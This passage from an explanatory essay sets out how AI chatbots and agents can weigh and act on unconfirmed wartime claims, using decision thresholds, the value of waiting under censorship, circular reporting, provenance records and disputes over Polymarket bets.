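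Many users want a shorter answer, and a voice assistant may have time for only two sentences: "Probably. The only sources are Northland's ministry and a ship's captain who saw a fireball, and Southland's law stops residents from reporting it." This keeps the likelihood, the sources and the reason for the silence, but leaves out the captain's limited view and Southland's denial, which the assistant can supply if the user asks for more.

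If a satellite image shows undamaged roofs the next morning and the same user returns, the chatbot should begin with the correction. It could say, "Last night I said the strike probably happened. A new satellite image shows the depot undamaged, so I now think it very likely did not." The chatbot should mention its earlier answer, even though a plain "no" would also be accurate, because the user may already have passed that answer on.

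## When an agent should act on an unconfirmed claim

An agent deciding whether to act on an unconfirmed claim needs to consider how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as how likely the claim is to be true. A chatbot that tells a user a strike "probably" happened can correct itself the next morning, but an agent steering a ship towards Tarn has to choose what to do that night.

### One probability, several actions

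Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, because one hypothesis can matter to many different actions. For example, after testing, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys, but not children.

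Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who announces a probability has already accepted that the figure is right and judged the evidence good enough to stop looking. That is true of agents too, since an agent with a ship at risk should search longer before settling on a number. But Jeffrey's division of labour, in which one party reports a probability and others decide how to act on it, suits agents well. Each user can apply a stored probability to a different decision, whereas if an agent stores "depot destroyed: accepted", the next agent can't tell which actions that acceptance was meant to support.

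### The action threshold

Let p be the agent's credence in a claim. Let B be how much better things go if the agent acts and the claim is true, compared with not acting, and C how much worse they go if it acts and the claim is false. The expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when:

p > C / (B + C)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

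The table applies the rule to four actions an agent might take in the war between Northland and Southland. The values are invented, and only the ratio of B to C affects the threshold.

| Action | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people to go to a shelter | 100 | 1 | about 1% |
| Hold a ship offshore until morning | 20 | 2 | about 9% |
| Send the ship to another port | 20 | 10 | about 33% |
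| Write the claim as fact in a lasting record | 1 | 9 | 90% |

An agent should send a shelter warning even when it thinks the reported attack is probably not coming. It can honestly say: "Go to the shelter now. The report of a launch is unconfirmed and may well be false." The agent should be much more confident before it records the attack as fact, because other agents will rely on the record without seeing its doubts, and because a hedged entry would be almost as useful as an unhedged one.

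More than one action can pass its threshold. If the agent's credence that the port is dangerous is 0.5, holding the ship has an expected gain of 9 and sending it elsewhere has an expected gain of 5. Both are better than sailing on, but holding is best.

High stakes should lower the threshold for acting on a claim, but not change the agent's credence in it. An agent that sends a warning at 2% should still record 2%, or the next agent will mistake its caution for evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. If the claim is "a missile will hit the port and injure the crew", p already includes the chance of injury, so the agent shouldn't also reduce B because the crew might escape unhurt.

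An agent that warns people whenever its credence passes 1% could be wrong 99 times for each time it is right, and people may stop going to the shelter. C should include that loss of trust. If it adds 4 to the harm of each false alarm, the threshold rises from about 1% to about 5%. An enemy can also exploit a low threshold. If Northland learns that one announcement makes every shipping agent avoid Tarn, it can close the port without firing a missile, and its announcements would then be poor evidence of an attack.

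### What waiting is worth

The medical threshold assumes that the doctor can't get more information. When a test is available, the doctor must also compare treating now with testing first, as *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* does. For an agent, waiting for news is a kind of test, but a censor may prevent the result from arriving.

Suppose Northland says it has mined Southland's coast road, and an agent must decide whether to send a supply convoy the long way round. The agent's credence in the claim is 0.6. Changing route gains B if the claim is true and loses C if it is false, and both are 10. Changing route now therefore has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Every hour of waiting brings the convoy closer to the road and reduces B by 1.

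Let q be the probability that reliable news settles the question within the hour, and assume it is the same whether or not the claim is true. If the news comes, the agent changes route only if the road is mined, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. If no news comes, changing route then has an expected gain of 5.4 − 4, or 1.4. So:

value of waiting one hour = 5.4q + 1.4(1 − q)

Where reporters can drive out and look, q might be 0.8. Waiting is then worth 4.6, more than twice as much as changing route at once. Under censorship, q might be 0.05. Waiting is then worth only 1.6, so the agent should change route at once, even though its evidence is the same. The two choices are equally good when q is 0.15.

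An agent that insists on a second source may keep waiting. After four hours B has fallen to 6, and changing route has an expected gain of 0.6 × 6 − 4, or −0.4. The agent now keeps the convoy on the coast road, although it still thinks the road is probably mined. Waiting for confirmation has had the same result as rejecting the claim would have.

Before it waits, an agent should therefore name the news it expects, who could send it and by when. If it can't, it should treat q as close to zero. Sometimes it can make waiting less harmful, for example by stopping the convoy at the last junction before the coast road. Some decisions can wait with almost no harm, such as when the agent leaves a claim marked "unconfirmed" in a record for another week.

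### A procedure for unconfirmed claims

Advice for ordinary readers often uses the four SIFT steps, which Win Without War's *Fake News in a Time of War* lists as stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original source. Under censorship, better coverage may not exist, so an agent also has to ask why it is missing. If the threshold for acting is low and time is short, the agent should act first and then work through the steps below.

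1. **Trace the claim to its origin.** The agent follows each attribution back until it reaches someone who claims to have seen the event or caused it. For footage, it looks for the earliest copy. Bellingcat's *Separating Fact from Fiction on Social Media in Times of Conflict* (2023) describes a video that people shared that October as new rocket fire. Its contributor Chris Osieck found that the video did come from Gaza, but from 13 May. Checking only the location would have missed the error.

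2. **List who could confirm or deny the claim, and what stops them.** For Tarn, the list would include residents, who risk prison; Southland's ministry, which wants to hide losses; satellite companies, which may be withholding images; and foreign ships' crews, who may be free to speak once they leave. The list should cover the user's own country too. Hickerson (2026), in *Information is a battlefield*, notes that the Pentagon has restricted access for established American news organisations.

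3. **Look for physical traces.** The agent writes down which traces it expects before it searches, because otherwise it may treat whatever it finds as support.

4. **Search in the local languages.** The agent should keep the original words beside its translation. On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook Ukraine Edition* warned that machine translation could distort even official Ukrainian statements, and advised readers to compare several credible translations. Confusing "shot down" with "hit" would reverse the meaning of a report.

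5. **Record the probability with its time.** An entry might read "20:00, 0.67 that missiles hit the depot, mainly from Northland's ministry and one ship's captain; provisional". The agent then compares the figure with the threshold for each action. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group that maps the front line in Ukraine, labels its map in a similar way. A note tells readers when edits are under way, and another tells them when the day's version is final, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025).

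6. **Set a date to look again.** The date should match an expected event, such as the next satellite pass. The agent should also decide now what it will do if nothing has arrived by then, because the censorship may outlast the decision.

7. **Correct earlier output.** This requires a list of everyone who received the claim, including users, other agents and the agent's own notes. The agent must also reconsider what it did because of the claim. If the depot turns out to be intact, someone has to tell the ship that is still waiting offshore.

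### When an agent's summary returns as a source

Suppose the shipping company's agent posts a notice on the company's website: "Tarn port unsafe after strike on depot." An insurer's agent finds the notice an hour later. It doesn't mention Northland's ministry, and a shipping company has no obvious reason to lie, so the notice looks like a second source. The insurer's agent publishes its own warning, which the shipping company's agent then finds.

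Northland's announcement alone justified a credence of 0.43. If the insurer's agent gives the notice the same likelihood ratio as the announcement, 3, its credence rises to 0.69. If the first agent then does the same with the insurer's warning, its credence rises to 0.87. Credence rises both times even though nobody has learned anything new about Tarn and neither agent has lied.

Something similar happened in March 2023, though not in a war. The Verge reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot said Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had said so, and Bard had relied on a joke in an online forum. Traced wartime examples of such a loop are harder to find, partly because pages seldom show what their writers read. But a chatbot's mistake about a war can end up where other chatbots can find it, as happened when Perplexity's automated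 account posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the Chinese cargo flights to Iran.

A provenance record gives the origin and history of a piece of content. For pictures and video, an industry standard called Content Credentials attaches a signed list that names the device or software that made the file and describes later edits. The signature reveals tampering with the list, but it doesn't show that a caption is true, and a screenshot doesn't include the list.

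Text needs a similar record. The shipping company's notice could include a record showing that a model wrote it, when it was written, and that the claim came from Northland's ministry. The insurer's agent could then trace the claim to the ministry and give the notice a likelihood ratio of 1. This works only if the record survives copying and the next agent reads it. A missing record is not evidence that a report is independent, since most pages published in good faith have none.

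Even a carefully kept record can be wrong for a few hours. ISW said someone made an unauthorised edit to its map of Ukraine on the night of 15 November 2025. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the edit showed a false Russian advance on Myrnohrad just as gamblers were waiting for the map to settle a bet. ISW removed the edit before its next working day and apologised, but didn't give a motive. An agent that copied the map that night would have stored a false claim from a source it had good reason to trust. It could have caught the error by recording when it copied the map and checking again the next day.

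### A bet on one reporter's account

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others often read the price as the event's probability. Polymarket, one such market, offered a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel on 10 March 2026.

That day something exploded in a wooded area about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. He relied on rescue services and video of the blast (Fabian, 2026, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*). Intercepted missiles didn't count as strikes under the contract, so the payout depended on whether a warhead or falling fragments had caused the explosion, and Fabian's short post became important evidence.

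Bettors had about $200,000 at stake when the day ended and added another $7 million while they argued over the result, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fabian later put the total at more than $14 million. The counts may use different methods, but both fit the finding in Bloomberg's *Missile Dispute, Reporter Threats Expose Prediction Market Risk* (2026) that over 90% of the betting came after the event.

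Strangers first asked Fabian politely to change "missile" to "fragments" in his report. Someone then circulated a faked screenshot in which he appeared to agree. An acquaintance offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim, who said he stood to lose $900,000, threatened Fabian's life and described his family. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

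The evidence for the threats goes beyond Fabian's own account. The Washington Post reviewed some of the messages, and Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. Some retellings exaggerated the threats. Yellow titled its article *The $14M Polymarket Bet That Got A Journalist Threatened At Gunpoint*, but Fabian describes only messages and calls.

What hit the ground is less certain. Fabian pointed to the size of the blast and said the Israeli military had verbally confirmed to him that it was a warhead. The military's daily report mentioned no strike, and its spokesperson had nothing to add six days later. One of the people pressing Fabian claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports. The omission from the daily report is weak evidence, since the military might not mention a harmless explosion in a forest. A credence of about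 0.9 that it was a warhead seems reasonable.

Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. If he had given in, agents would have seen a correction from the original source, which is normally strong evidence that the first report was wrong. Suppose a reporter would correct a mistaken report with probability 0.5 and wrongly "correct" an accurate one with probability 0.02. A correction would then lower an agent's credence in a warhead from 0.9 to about 0.26. If threats raised the probability of "correcting" an accurate report to 0.2, the credence should fall only to about 0.78. An agent should therefore keep the first version of an important report and, when the report changes, check whether anyone had a financial stake in it.

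The market price would have been poor corroboration. Traders were reading Fabian's post, so treating the post and the price as separate evidence would count one report twice. By the following week, they were mostly betting on how holders of a cryptocurrency token would vote to settle the dispute.

A market's final result can mislead too. This contract was to pay "No" if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. A similar contract for 25 March, which Struct reproduces, set a three-day limit and would pay "No" even if confirmation came later. Under censorship, "No" may mean only that censors blocked confirmation until the deadline passed. An agent that stored such a result as "Iran did not strike" could be recording a false rejection.

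Prediction market prices from before an event can contain information that people aren't allowed to publish. One anonymous user won $400,000 by betting on Maduro's removal hours before US forces seized him. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports on accounts that won 98% of their bets. A sudden large bet on an attack might therefore justify an easy precaution. But the bettor could be guessing or trying to start a rumour, so the bet would not justify reporting that an attack is coming.

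Some developers may want an agent to settle such bets. The agent should be able to answer "unresolved", and it should not let one person's article decide the outcome, because that would give losing bettors a reason to threaten the author.

### When an agent should keep a true claim to itself

The threshold formula assumes that acting on a true claim does good. Publishing a true claim can do harm precisely because it is true. Let b be the benefit to readers if the claim is true, h the harm that publication does in that case, and C the cost of publishing it if it is false. The expected gain from publishing is:

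p(b − h) − (1 − p)C

If h is greater than b, this is negative at every credence, so more evidence cannot justify publication. An agent that applied the ordinary threshold, however, would become more willing to publish as it became more certain.

Reporting exactly where a Northland missile landed can help Northland aim the next one. Residents may only need to know which district to avoid, and rescuers, who need the address, can get it privately. The harm is smaller if Northland already has satellite pictures of the crater. An agent should also consider what its answer adds to facts already online. Ten posts that each mention one street may reveal little, but a map that combines them could show Northland how accurate its missiles are.

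A witness may be in more danger than a military site. Suppose a resident of Tarn films the fire from a kitchen window. If an agent writes "a resident of the top floor opposite the customs house", the police can identify the witness without a name. The provenance record that protects against circular reporting can also identify the witness, since it may contain the time, the place and the account that posted the video. The agent could restrict access to that record and publish only that a witness with a direct view reported a fire. Readers then can't check the witness themselves, so the agent should say in its answer that it is withholding details.

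An agent can also disclose a belief by acting on it. Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on Polymarket, and the authorities described the case as an acute risk to operational security, according to The Jerusalem Post. An enemy watching the prices could learn from such bets when an attack is due. Similarly, if a shipping agent with confidential information moves every vessel out of Tarn overnight, anyone tracking ships can guess what it knows.

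Governments use the same arguments to justify censorship, and an agent shouldn't accept them for everything a censor forbids. Knowing that a market was attacked, or how many civilians died there, rarely helps anyone aim a missile. When an agent withholds a location, it should say so instead of claiming not to know or denying the strike. It can tell the user, "A missile landed in the port district. I'm not giving the exact place, because that could help whoever fired it."
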